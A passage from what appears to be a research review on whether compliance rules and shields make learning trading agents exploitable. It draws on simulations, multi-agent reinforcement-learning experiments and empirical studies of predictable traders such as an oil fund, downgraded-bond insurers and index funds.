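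The setup helped the learner. The reward formula that Tsaknaki and colleagues give credits each purchase immediately, which favours steady buying, and the simulation forced the learner to sell at the end. These two features alone produce the basic shape of the manipulation, so the learner's main achievement was to find profitable order sizes. The market also had no other traders, so the profit came from the price formula and there was no victim whose loss could be measured.

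Detecting what another trader is doing can be harder than making a profit. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from public price quotes whether the informed trader knew anything about the asset's value. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The classifier saw only quotes, whereas a rival looking for a capped seller would have more evidence, such as repeated orders exactly at the cap. But a rival that found no sign of a cap in the quotes could easily conclude that the seller had no cap.

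### How to test a rule-bound agent

These experiments leave out the comparison that would show whether a compliance rule makes an agent exploitable. A test of that would train rivals against an agent with the rule and against an otherwise identical agent without it:

1. Train the rule-bound agent and an unconstrained twin in the same market, with the same learning method, the same information and the same number of training days. Repeat this from several random starting points.
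2. Freeze both agents, so that they stop learning, and record what each earns on new days against the original rivals.
3. Train new rivals from scratch against each frozen agent. Use several learning methods and several starting points for each, and give every rival the same stated budget of training days.
4. For each frozen agent, pick the rival that earned the most for itself on one set of days. Then measure the agent's earnings against that rival on a fresh set.
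5. Work out the response loss of each agent and subtract the twin's from the rule-bound agent's.

The twin has to be free of the rule in training as well as in the test. Borjigin and He's unconstrained agent would not qualify, because they penalised its violations during training. The training also needs to be repeated, because identical training can produce agents with very different returns, as Yıldız and colleagues found with their unconstrained agents. With only one agent of each kind, an experimenter could mistake a lucky or unlucky training run for an effect of the rule.

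The frozen agents are easier targets than agents that a firm retrains regularly, so the result applies to an agent that stays the same while its rivals learn.

Rivals should train for their own profit because that is what trading firms do. In another experiment by Bao and Liu, two sellers were each penalized whenever the other did better. Their combined selling costs were about twice as high as when each was trained to reduce only its own costs, and both were worse off. Rivals trained this way would make almost any agent look exploitable.

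The best rival needs to be tested on days that were not used to choose it. A rival that comes first among many has usually been lucky as well as good, so its results on the days used to choose it would overstate its profit, and possibly the agent's loss too.

It would also help to run the test twice, once with rivals that know nothing about the rule and once with rivals that know it exactly. If both groups do equally well, secrecy does not protect the firm, but if only the informed rivals profit, the firm has a good reason to keep its rule private.

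Suppose the first two steps gave the selling costs that Borjigin and He measured, 2.15 basis points for the capped seller and 2.05 for the unconstrained one. If new rivals raised these costs to 2.65 and 2.40, the response losses would be 0.50 and 0.35 basis points. Exploitation due to the rule would be the difference, 0.15 basis points, or $150 on a $10 million order. The capped seller would lose the other 0.35 basis points even without the cap.

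Measuring an effect this small takes a lot of data. If each of the four averages came from 100 separate days, and costs varied from day to day as much as in Borjigin and He's market, the final figure would have a standard error of about 0.44, almost three times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 3,400 days for each average. Using the same simulated days and the same random orders in all four tests would probably reduce the number of days needed considerably.

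The experimenter should also record what every other trader gains or loses, because the rival's profit alone would have been misleading in both of Byrd's experiments.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An agent's exploitability depends on how much the worst possible rival could hurt it. The damage done by a rival trained in an experiment is therefore only a lower bound. If the attack fails, the agent may still have a weakness that this rival did not find with the training it had.

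In matching pennies, an agent that shows heads 70% of the time loses an average of 0.4 a round to a rival that always shows tails. It loses 0.32 to a rival that is still experimenting and shows tails 90% of the time, and it breaks even against one that has learned nothing and plays 50/50. The agent is equally exploitable in all three cases.

In the high-volatility tests by Tsaknaki and colleagues, a profitable manipulation certainly existed, but the learner's average profit, though positive, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So was the average profit of a strategy they calculated with complete knowledge of the market. If the learner's measured average was accurate, it would have taken about 6,200 test runs instead of 1,000 to distinguish its profit clearly from zero. An experimenter who didn't know how the market worked might have concluded from these results that the market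 was safe from manipulation.

Different attack methods also miss different weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compared their learned exploiter with an older poker method, which looks a short way ahead and judges the position by a hand-written rule of thumb. Against a player that always calls, the older method found 99% of the available profit and the learned exploiter found 69%. Against a player that acts at random, the older method found 65% and the learned exploiter found 99%. A test should therefore use several methods, because either of these alone would have missed about a third of the profit available against one of the players.

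The lower bound applies to the worst loss that any rival could cause, but response loss is measured against a rival that maximises its own profit, and in markets a badly trained rival can do more harm than a well-trained one. In the earlier example of a capped seller and a rival that sells first, the rival earned the most, $1,000, by selling 10,000 shares, which cost the seller $2,000. If the rival mistakenly sold 15,000 shares, it would earn only $750 but cost the seller $3,000, so a test with that rival would overstate the response loss. Experimenters can check for this by training the rivals for longer and seeing whether the agent's loss changes as the rivals' profits rise.

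How much training a rival needs to find the weakness also matters. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is, by the usual definition, as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but it is much harder to learn to beat. A trading firm would want to know whether rivals need ten days or ten years of data to find its agent's weakness, so a test should report the agent's loss at several stages of the rivals' training.

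Rivals' failure to exploit a seller is stronger evidence that the seller is hard to exploit if the same rivals have succeeded against another one. Before testing a capped seller, an experimenter could test the rivals on an easy target, such as a seller that trades exactly 500 shares every minute in a market where the profit from trading ahead of it is known. If they can't learn to exploit that seller, their failure against the capped one is almost no evidence about whether the cap can be exploited.

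## How real markets have treated predictable traders

Real markets include traders whose rules force them to buy or sell at times that others can predict. Theories of predatory trading predict that rivals will worsen the prices these traders get, while theories of sunshine trading predict an improvement. Studies of an oil fund, insurers, large share orders and index funds have found examples of both. The rivals in these markets had years to learn and risked their own money. But nobody could observe the same trader with and without its rule, so it is hard to separate exploitation from the ordinary cost of trading quickly.

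### An oil fund that announces its trades

The United States Oil Fund gives investors exposure to the price of crude oil without storing any. It holds futures, which are contracts to buy oil in a later month at a price agreed now. Before each contract expires, the fund sells it and buys the next one, which is called a roll. The fund publishes its roll dates, and anyone can estimate the size of a roll from its published assets. The fund follows this schedule because it has promised investors to track a particular benchmark, not because a law requires it.

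By early 2009 the fund held more than $4.2 billion, and its sales made up as much as 16% of a day's trading in the expiring contract. Newspapers reported that speculators were profiting at its expense. *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) checked this for the 12 rolls between March 2008 and February 2009, using regulators' records that identify the account behind every trade.

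| Measure | Expiring contract, other days | Expiring contract, roll days | Next contract, other days | Next contract, roll days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best buying and selling prices (basis points) | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Contracts on offer near the best price, on the side the fund needed | 48 | 53 | 19 | 21 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity | 9,698 | 10,470 | 860 | 1,416 |

Trading was slightly cheaper on roll days, even though the fund was placing a very large order. More account holders were also willing to take the other side, as sunshine trading theory predicts.

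Bessembinder and colleagues then looked for predatory trading. They took the accounts that ended the week of a roll with about the same position they had started with, and sorted them by whether they traded with or against the fund before, during and after the roll day. Clearly more accounts than usual sold the expiring contract in the days before the roll day, then bought it on that day and afterwards. They found no increase in accounts selling alongside the fund on the roll day. However, they used each account's net trading over the whole day, so they could have missed a trader that sold seconds before the fund and bought back minutes later.

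Selling ahead of the fund can raise the price the fund gets. Bessembinder and colleagues show this with a model in which part of each trade's effect on the price fades. Suppose the fund sells 20 units at a starting price of $100, and each unit sold temporarily lowers the price by 5 cents. With no rivals, the fund gets $99 a unit. A single rival that knows about the sale profits most by selling some units beforehand and buying some during the sale. If half of the effect of its early selling has faded by then, the fund gets about $99.19 under the model's formulas. If only a tenth has faded, the fund gets about $98.85. With many competing rivals, it gets about $99.17 even if only a tenth has faded.

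In the oil market, more than 98% of a trade's temporary effect on the expiring contract's price disappeared within a minute. In the less active next contract, about a third remained after three minutes. Rivals that sold hours before the fund therefore did it little harm, but a rival that sold seconds before could have hurt it. Rivals knew the day of the roll but not the minute, because the fund routinely used contracts that guaranteed it the day's closing price and let the other party choose when to trade. A capped seller that trades every minute lacks this protection.

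Rolling still cost the fund about 25 basis points each time between 2006 and 2013, or 3% a year, because prices moved against it. On $4.2 billion, that is about $10.5 million a month. Measured from 20 days before expiry, the next contract gained 18 basis points on the expiring one before the fund's usual roll dates, 15 during them, and 11 soon afterwards, when funds tracking a broad commodity index were also rolling. All 44 basis points disappeared in the last five days before expiry, which suggests that the moves reflected pressure from the rolls and not news about oil.

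Some of the 18 points probably came from traders trading ahead of the fund. But those traders also bought from the fund on the roll day, and without them the price might have moved further while it was trading. The 25 points can't be divided into exploitation and ordinary cost without knowing what a secret roll of the same size would have cost. Bessembinder and colleagues consider the cost moderate. They cite a study of the US Treasury market, one of the most liquid in the world, in which prices fell by 9 to 18 basis points ahead of government auctions.

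In April 2020, new limits from regulators and its broker led the fund to start an unscheduled sale of all its June contracts. The gap between June and July prices swung sharply, according to InvestmentNews' *Oil ETF roils already volatile crude markets* (2020). The market was already in turmoil, so this is only weak evidence that surprise made the sale more expensive.

### Insurers that have to sell downgraded bonds

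Regulators either forbid US insurers to hold bonds rated below investment grade, the dividing line between safer and riskier borrowers, or make them keep much more capital against such bonds. The rule is public, so rivals can often see a forced sale coming. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in an early draft of *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, studied 1,179 bonds that fell below the line between 2001 and 2005. About 78% of them had been rated just one step above it.

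Adjusted for movements in the wider market, the median bond's price was already down about 10% two weeks before the downgrade and stayed there until about four weeks after it. It had recovered most of the loss by week 16 and was down only about 2% at week 20. An investor who bought in the first five weeks after the downgrade and sold in weeks 16 to 20 made a median abnormal return of about 6%.

The bad news in the downgrade doesn't explain the recovery. Bonds downgraded to the lowest investment grade, which insurers could keep without extra capital, fell by less than 4% and stayed down. Among bonds downgraded below investment grade, those held by insurers with little spare capital were down 14% in the first five weeks, compared with 8% for those held by stronger insurers. Sales of similar size unrelated to a downgrade caused no comparable fall and recovery.

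Buyers were scarce because the rule also discouraged other insurers, who were the most natural buyers. Insurers held about a third of a typical investment-grade bond but only 8% of a riskier one. In *Rising from the Ashes*, Momin found that dealers first took the unwanted bonds into their own inventories. Prices recovered over six to seven months as the dealers gradually resold the bonds to new investors.

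Much of the insurers' loss may therefore be the ordinary cost of selling quickly when there are few buyers. A dealer that holds a risky bond for months needs a discount, whether or not a rule forced the sale. Some buyers may also have traded ahead of the insurers, a possibility that Ellul and colleagues mention but do not test. Only losses from such trading would count as a response loss, since the dealers' discount is a direct cost of the rule.

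In the six weeks starting with the downgrade, an insurer that held a bond sold any of it in only about 7% of cases. Insurers' share of the median bond fell from 31% just before the downgrade to 23% two quarters later. Insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell immediately, so an insurer could partly protect itself by holding more capital in advance.

Ambrose, Cai and Helwege apply sunshine trading theory to these sales and expect little price pressure, since dealers know that a rule is causing the sales and can prepare by reducing their inventories or lining up buyers. But this works only if someone has the money to buy. In the 2011 published version of their study, Ellul and colleagues report that the price effects appear larger when the insurance industry is in distress and other potential buyers are short of capital.

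A rule can keep producing discounts even when everyone knows in advance that traders will sell on certain dates. Rapp and Waibel (2025) studied US bank dealers under the Basel rules, which are international bank capital standards. Near the end of each quarter, the banks cut their corporate bond holdings by selling at a discount. The buyers were investment institutions and dealers outside the banking system, which operate under different rules.

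### Large orders sent in slices

Investors who split a large order into regular slices usually do so by habit and don't announce it, so rivals have to infer the rest of the order from its first few slices. In *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, Sağlam (2020) built three simple signals from patterns in the slices and found that orders with stronger signals cost more to execute.

That alone doesn't show that rivals caused the higher cost, since investors might trade their most difficult orders in the most regular way. Sağlam therefore looked at two changes that made orders harder to anticipate, an increase in random trading and a US ban on sending orders to an exchange without a broker's checks. In both cases, predictable slices added less to costs. With the ban, a rule on rivals reduced the cost of another trader's predictability.

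*Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (2020) found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, tended to buy and sell just before other investors did. The effect was stronger when those investors had more trouble disguising their orders. Some of the firms were consistently better at this than others, and faster reactions to news did not explain the results.

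Visible slices can also help the trader. In the model in *Order Splitting and Searching for a Counterparty* (van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm, 2018), slices show that a large trader is present, which helps a large buyer and a large seller find each other. In *Predictability of Order Imbalance, Market Quality and Equity Cost of Capital*, Bianchi, Büchner and Kozhan (2019) found that shares were easier to trade when the balance of buying and selling was more predictable. This finding covers the whole market for a share, so one predictable trader could still be losing money in it.

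### Index funds

An index fund promises its investors that it will match a list of shares. The index provider usually announces changes to the list days ahead. Many funds wait to trade until the market close on the day a change takes effect, because trading earlier could make their returns differ from the index's.

*Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?*, a study by Sida Li, compared US index funds that reveal what they will trade and when with funds that hide the dates or the targets. Funds that revealed their trades paid 67 basis points per trade, while the others paid 33 to 37, as Baxter-Derrington reports in *'Poor execution strategies' cost ETFs $1.7bn in rebalancing costs*. Because both kinds of fund have to follow an index, the difference of 30 to 34 basis points is a rough estimate of what it costs a fund to reveal its trades in advance. Funds that hide their trades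 may also differ in other ways, such as which shares they hold.

The yearly cost is much smaller, because index funds trade little. Gordon's *Rebalancing costs are silent killer of ETF returns* gives a median turnover of 16% for 2020. If a fund pays an extra 30 to 34 basis points on 16% of its portfolio, its investors lose about 5 basis points a year.

Observers disagree about whether to call this loss exploitation. BNN Bloomberg (2022) quotes some who think faster traders are exploiting the funds by buying first, and others who think large trades naturally cost more. Northway, who supports index funds, argues in *The passive arbitrage cost is not material* that savers need not worry. He also points out that the cost is hard to see, because trading ahead of the funds changes the prices used in the index as well as the prices the funds pay. A fund can therefore match its index perfectly and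 still lose money to rivals. A learning agent rewarded only for matching an index would have no reason to avoid this loss, because the loss would not affect its reward.

Estimates for individual index changes are higher. Using a model rather than trading records, *On the hidden costs of passive investing* (2025) calculates that waiting until the close costs hundreds of basis points more than buying a small part of the shares in advance. A trader who bought after the announcement and sold to the funds at the close could earn several hundred basis points, by the same model. Financial Planning's *The hidden costs of low-fee passive index funds* reports that Dimensional, a firm that sells competing funds, found a matching price pattern in five indices outside the US between 2014 and 2023, with shares joining an index rising before the change and falling back afterwards.

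Some of index funds' losses have little to do with their timetable. Alpha Architect's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication* describes research by Marco Sammon and John Shim, published in January 2025, on funds that adjust their holdings when companies issue shares or buy them back. These adjustments tend to make the funds buy at high prices and sell at low ones, a loss that hiding the trades would not prevent.

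Habit can make a fund's trades predictable, as following an index does. Many pension funds keep fixed proportions of shares and bonds, so they sell shares after share prices rise. In a simulation by Cam Harvey and his co-authors, using prices from 1997 to 2023, this rebalancing cost more than 8 basis points a year, or about $16 billion across US retirement savings. The researchers attribute at least part of the price effect to front-running, according to InvestmentNews' *Duke’s Cam Harvey pegs cost of portfolio rebalancing at $16B*.

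### Why some predictable trades cost more

| Trader | Source of the rule | What rivals knew in advance | Who could take the other side | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil fund | Promise to investors | Day, direction and rough size | Thousands of accounts | 0.25% per roll |
| Insurers | Law | The rule, and which bonds were near the line | Few, since other insurers had the same rule | About 6% for the median bond sold soon after a downgrade |
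| Investors splitting orders | Habit | Nothing until the first slices | Many traders, if they noticed the order | Higher when the pattern was clearer |
| Open index funds | Promise to investors | Shares, direction and date | Many traders, but other index funds wanted the same shares | 0.67% per trade |

The costs are not strictly comparable because the markets differ so much. About 400 of the expiring oil contracts changed hands each minute on an ordinary day, while insurers traded the median downgraded bond only 27 times in the whole study. Still, the insurers' sales appear to have cost far more than the oil fund's trades, even though the insurers' rule was no easier to see than the fund's schedule. The number of traders free to buy and the money they had available seem to have mattered more than how well rivals knew the rule.

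Traders whose plans were visible lost more when rivals could trade just ahead of their orders and natural buyers had no time to arrive. Traders that had made their own rules could adjust them. The oil fund spread each roll over four days after February 2009, and some index funds hide the dates on which they trade. Insurers can't change their capital rules, just as an agent behind a shield can't change the rules the shield enforces.

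### From human rivals to learning agents

Many of the rivals in these studies could read the rule in a prospectus, an index announcement or a regulation. Their behaviour is good evidence of what happens once rivals know a rule, but little evidence of whether a learning agent would discover it from profits and losses. The studies of sliced orders are more relevant here, because those rivals had to recognise a pattern in the trading itself.

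How often the pattern repeats also affects how easily a program can learn it. The oil fund rolled 12 times a year, so a program learning only from live trading would see few examples. A capped seller that trades every minute would provide 390 a day, although the profit from each would be small and hard to distinguish from noise. Learning agents can also practise in simulators, where a weakness too small to interest a human trader might be worth finding.

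Simulations could exaggerate how much a rule-bound trader is exploited. The number of accounts supplying liquidity in the oil fund's next contract rose by almost two-thirds on roll days, because outsiders could see an opportunity and join in. A simulated market with one rule-bound seller and two or three learning rivals has no outsiders, so the rivals face less competition than they would on a busy exchange. An experiment that let more traders enter when the seller's discount grew large enough would be a fairer test for liquid markets. A small, fixed group of buyers would be closer to the market for downgraded bonds.

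## What happens to a market when only some agents are bound

Compliance rules usually apply to more than one trader, but they may not constrain everyone in the market. Bank dealers subject to the Basel rules trade with institutions that are not, and a few firms ignore the ban on spoofing that others obey. In a mixed market, a rule can change how everyone trades, including agents that never had to follow it. The market as a whole may do better while the agents that keep the rule do worse, and an average over all agents would not show this.

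### One coin each

Five agents each have one coin, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 2.5 and splits it equally among all five, including those that kept their coins. A coin in the pot returns only 0.5 to its owner, so agents that care only about their own payoff keep their coins and end up with 1 each. Suppose a rule forces one agent to contribute. It ends up with 0.5, and the other four end up with 1.5 each. The average rises from 1 to 1.3, but the contributor has half of what it would have had without the rule.

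| Agents that must contribute | Payoff of each bound agent | Payoff of each free agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 2.5 |

With three bound agents, even the bound ones earn more than they would with no rule. Each would still gain 0.5 from an exemption, however many others the rule binds. The lone contributor's loss of 0.5 is entirely a direct cost, with no response loss, because the free agents keep their coins both before and after the rule is introduced.

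Chatterji and Acar ran this game with five learning agents, with shields on anywhere from none to all five. The shields always made an agent contribute, so shielded agents were fully bound. The multiplier varied at random around an average, which ranged from 0.5 to 7.5 across the experiments. When the average multiplier was between 1 and 5, where contributing helps the group but costs the contributor, more shields led to more contributions and a higher average reward. When the average multiplier was 0.5, so that coins in the pot lost half their value on average, more shields lowered the average reward.

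Chatterji and Acar report the group's contributions and average reward, but they don't separate the rewards of shielded and unshielded agents. By the arithmetic above, a lone shielded agent could have lost heavily while the average improved. Part of the rise in contributions is also automatic, because two agents that always contribute bring the group's rate to at least 40% whatever the other three do. Only a rate above 40% would show that the unshielded agents had changed their behaviour.

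### When binding one agent changes the equilibrium

In the coin game, a free agent does best by keeping its coin no matter how many others must contribute. In other games, binding one agent changes what is best for the others. A standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

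In Chatterji and Acar's version, two agents without shields almost always hunted hares and earned 2 each per round. When both had shields that ruled out hares, they earned 5 each. The shields moved the agents from a poor equilibrium to a better one, where neither would have gained by being the only one to go back to hares.

Chatterji and Acar bound both agents, but their payoffs also show what could happen if only one were shielded. In a third equilibrium they describe, each agent hunts the stag 60% of the time and earns an average of 2.6. This implies that an agent hunting the stag alone gets −1, while its partner gets 3 for a hare. If both agents were hunting hares and a rule made one of them always hunt the stag, that agent's payoff would at first fall from 2 to −1, a direct cost of 3. Its partner would then do better to hunt the stag too, earning 5 instead of 3, and the bound agent would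 also earn 5. The bound agent's response loss would be −6, so it would end up 3 better off than with no rule.

In a larger version of the stag hunt, agents move around a grid, harvesting plants alone or hunting stags together. With two agents and no shields, the average reward was 16 per episode. A weak shield, which required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, raised it to 80, and a stricter one raised it to 393. Failed solo hunts also increased, from 5.5 per episode without shields to about 14 with the weak shield and about 11 with the stricter one.

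With five agents on the grid, the number of stags caught and the average reward both rose steadily as more agents had the stricter shield. An agent that hunts alone incurs the penalty itself, and shielded agents may have hunted alone more often while they waited for others to join in, but Chatterji and Acar don't report which agents were penalized.

### Agents that share a network

How much the shielded agents influenced the others depended partly on how the agents learned. In some of Chatterji and Acar's experiments, each agent had its own neural networks. In others, the agents shared a critic network, which estimates how good a situation is, or both the critic and the actor network, which chooses actions. When a shielded agent updates a shared actor, it also changes how the unshielded agents behave.

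Full sharing had the strongest effect. On the grid, a fully sharing group with only two shielded agents caught clearly more stags than groups that shared less. In the coin game with an average multiplier of 0.5, full sharing produced the most contributions, even though contributing lowered the free agents' own rewards. The free agents had learned to contribute, which a profit-seeking agent trained separately would have stopped doing.

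Rival firms do not share parameters, so the relevant experiments are those with separate networks, where the shields had less influence. Firms that use the same supplier's trading model might be an exception, if the supplier keeps training it on data from all of them.

### How a market adjusts to one spoofer

The information in an honest order book is like the common pot because every trader can use it, including those who place fake orders. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) extends an earlier model by Wang and Wellman to study what happens when one trader abuses that information and the others can change their strategies in response.

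The simulated markets had 28 or 65 ordinary traders, none of whom spoofed. Each could use one of eleven strategies. Seven ignored the order book and set prices from the trader's own estimate of the asset's value. The other four used recent orders to predict which prices someone would accept. For most of the session, the spoofer kept a fake buy order for 200 units just below the best genuine bid. Genuine orders on each side of the book totaled only 12 units on average in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one.

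Wang and colleagues first added the spoofer without letting anyone adjust. In the smaller markets, the traders that used the order book lost 184 in total, about 1% of the most that all traders together could have gained. Those that ignored it gained 19. In the larger markets, the loss was 238 and the gain was 40. The gains were far smaller than the losses because false prices also led to worse matches between buyers and sellers, which reduced the total gains from trade.

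The spoofer also gained little. In another test in the smaller markets, it bought one unit, pushed the price up and then sold. It made 206.1 on average, against 201.8 when it traded the same way without spoofing. As in Byrd's study, the misled traders lost far more than the spoofer gained.

Wang and colleagues then let the ordinary traders switch among the eleven strategies and searched for new equilibria. The table shows some of their results for 65 traders. Where they found more than one equilibrium, the table gives the range or both values.

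| Market | Traders using the order book, no spoofer | With spoofer | Ordinary traders' total gains, no spoofer | With spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady value, good private information | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Steady value, poor private information | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
| Volatile value, good private information | 37% | 29% or 0% | 42,455 | 41,815 or 39,502 |
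| Volatile value, poor private information | 89% | 71% | 42,981 | 43,143 |

Fewer traders used the order book once a spoofer was present, but in most markets many still did, because the book was still useful even with one large fake order in it. When some traders use the book and others ignore it at equilibrium, both groups must earn about the same, or traders would switch. The traders who use the book therefore no longer bear the whole loss.

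Switching protects individual traders, including those that keep a ban on spoofing, but it can reduce the market's total gains. At one equilibrium in the volatile market with good private information, everyone stopped using the order book and total gains fell by 7%. In the two markets with poor private information, total gains were slightly higher with the spoofer, but the differences were within the margin of error.

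The spoofer in these tests followed a script, so the estimated harm is probably too low. Gu (2024) compared a similar scripted spoofer with one trained by reinforcement learning and another with carefully tuned settings. Both were strongly profitable and damaged the market more than the scripted one did.

### A norm that led agents to their exploiters

Keeping a rule can also change whom an agent deals with. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained populations of 16 agents with different goals. In each episode, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

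Some agents maximised their own payoff. Others had moral or antisocial goals, such as raising the pair's combined payoff, making payoffs equal or hurting the pair. One type followed a norm under which it lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated in its previous game. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types.

Agents with cooperative goals generally earned less than selfish or antisocial ones, and the norm-followers earned the least. They learned to choose partners that always defected, because with such a partner they could never break the norm. Many antisocial agents chose the norm-followers in return, and earned especially high payoffs when norm-followers were the majority.

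The norm didn't require any of this. It allowed an agent to defect against a known defector, which would have earned it 1 instead of 0. But the norm-followers' reward counted only violations, so they weren't trained to increase their payoff. A trader that maximised profit within the same norm would have avoided these partners or defected against them. A trading firm runs a similar risk if it sets a compliance penalty so large that it outweighs profit, because an agent trained that way may also seek out situations where it can't break the rule, however unprofitable they are.

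The average cooperation rate was misleading here too. When norm-followers were in the majority, about 60% of actions were cooperative, not far below the 70% in the most cooperative populations. But the norm-followers, half of the population, cooperated almost all the time, so they accounted for most of the 60%.

Cooperative majorities also did not reliably make a selfish agent more cooperative. When most of the others tried to maximise combined payoffs, the selfish agent's cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. It cooperated most, nearly 40% of the time, among agents that aimed for equal payoffs, and those agents cooperated only about 40% of the time themselves.

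### Boycotting rule-breakers

Agents that must keep a rule would be on more equal terms with the others if breaking it stopped being profitable. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make rule-breaking unprofitable without a regulator. Five agents gathered apples from trees that died if an agent took too many. A rule limited each agent to three apples at a time, but one agent took up to five.

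The other four could observe how many apples each agent had collected, and a detector identified the rule-breaker. Sun and colleagues then had each of the four maximise its own reward minus B times the average reward of the rule-breakers, where B sets the strength of the boycott. The table shows how many apples the agents actually collected.

| Boycott strength (B) | Average rule-keeper | Rule-breaker |
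|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976 | 1,063 |
| 0.5 | 964 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 950 | 892 |
| 1.5 | 949 | 872 |
| 2 | 910 | 818 |

If all five kept the rule, each collected about 985 apples. Without a boycott, the rule-breaker collected about 79 more than that by taking more than its share. A boycott of strength 1 turned this gain into a loss of 93, but it also reduced the harvest of each of the other four by about 26 apples. In another experiment, the rule-breaker could gather faster than the rest, and the boycott needed a strength of 1.5 to make cheating unprofitable.

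A third experiment had ten agents, eight of which always kept the rule. Before the boycott, each of the remaining two did better by breaking it, whatever the other did. With a boycott of strength 2, an agent that broke the rule alone collected 481 apples instead of 728. If both broke it, either could gain by complying again, but only by about 5 apples, less than 1%. A learning agent might not detect so small a gain, so a boycott may be better at keeping agents compliant than at getting rule-breakers to comply again.

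Sun and colleagues assume that at least 80% of agents keep the rule and that the detector works. They also build a preference for boycotting into the rule-keepers. A profit-seeking firm would prefer to let its competitors pay for the boycott. On an anonymous exchange, it couldn't tell whose orders to refuse. Where it could tell, competition law might forbid rivals from agreeing to a boycott.

An agent may give up less by undercutting a rival than by refusing to deal with it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained a market maker only to reduce a competitor's reward. The competitor earned 81 against it, compared with 193 against an ordinary profit-seeking rival. The hostile market maker earned 261, 5% less than the 275 the ordinary rival had earned. It offered customers prices much closer to the market price and took 84% of the trades.

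This method could punish a rule-breaker, but it would work just as well against a rule-keeper, especially one whose rules stopped it from matching the lower prices. Customers would gain in either case. The average gap between buying and selling prices was 4.0 with the hostile market maker and 4.6 with the ordinary one.

### Choosing whom to trade with

Agents can also avoid rule-breakers out of self-interest alone. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained purely selfish agents on the same prisoner's dilemma. Agents paired at random learned to defect and never stopped, but most agents eventually cooperated when each could see the others' last actions and choose its partner.

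For about the first 2,500 episodes, the agents mostly defected against each other. They then learned to pick cooperative partners and defect against them, so for a while partner choice made exploitation worse. But cooperative agents also attracted more partners, which gave them more chances to earn. After about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect against those that had exploited others, and by about 15,000 most games ended in mutual cooperation.

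Other agents would have had reason to exploit a rule-bound agent in the early stage and to choose it as a partner later. It might lose a lot of money before its reputation helped. The result also depends on agents choosing partners for profit, which Tennant and colleagues' norm-followers did not do.

Dealers and their clients often know whom they are trading with, so a reputation for keeping the rules could bring in business. Exchanges that hide traders' identities are closer to the random matching in which cooperation never developed.

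### Fines and detection

A fine makes misconduct unprofitable without asking competitors to do anything. If misconduct brings an extra gain G, the chance of detection is p and the fine is F, a trader that cares only about its average profit will break the rule only when

G > p × F.

In Wang and colleagues' smaller markets, spoofing added about 4.3 to the spoofer's average profit. If a regulator caught one in 100 spoofing sessions, the fine would have to exceed 430 to make spoofing unprofitable, which is about twice what the spoofer earned in a session from all its trading. If it caught one in ten, the fine would only have to exceed 43.

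Learning agents complicate this calculation because they respond only to fines that they experience or that their developers simulate. Suppose an agent trains for 100 sessions of live trading, with a 1% chance of a fine in each. It has a 37% chance of never being fined, in which case it may learn to treat spoofing as safe. It would learn more reliably from small, frequent fines than from large, rare ones, even if the average cost were the same.

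Catching spoofers is hard because cancelling orders is normal. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of the orders they leave waiting on Nasdaq, half of them in less than a second. Regulators have to show that the trader never meant to trade. A detector that relied on cancellations alone would also flag many honest traders, and fining them would add to the cost of competing honestly.

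Fines can deter later misconduct, but they don't repay an agent that has already lost to a rule-breaker unless some of the money goes to the victims. Exchanges can instead make misconduct less profitable. Wang and colleagues tested an exchange that hid the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the order book, so a spoofer had to place fake orders further from the current price for other traders to see them.

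When the whole order book was visible, a trader free to spoof did so at every equilibrium found in three test markets. Hiding one level of the book ended spoofing in the least volatile market and at three of the four equilibria in the moderately volatile one. In the most volatile market, spoofing continued at one of two equilibria, and honest traders did worse than with the full book because they lost useful information.

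### Sellers that learn to be patient

Unconstrained agents may also learn to compete less aggressively with each other without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, looked for it among sellers. Two agents each had 100 units to sell over ten periods, starting at a price of 10, and each agent's sales lowered the price for both.

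The two sellers together do best if each sells ten units per period. This costs each of them 13.00 on an order worth 1,000, by the paper's formulas. But each can gain by selling before the other pushes the price down. In the competitive benchmark that Koulouris and Campajola use, both sell about 19 units in the first period and fewer later, which raises each seller's cost to 13.66.

In Koulouris and Campajola's experiments, sellers that saw only the current price, the time and their own remaining units stayed close to the competitive benchmark. When they could also see earlier prices and their own earlier trades, both sellers often did better than the benchmark. They sold more slowly than competitors would, but less evenly than full cooperation requires. Training them for up to 60,000 episodes did not bring them to full cooperation.

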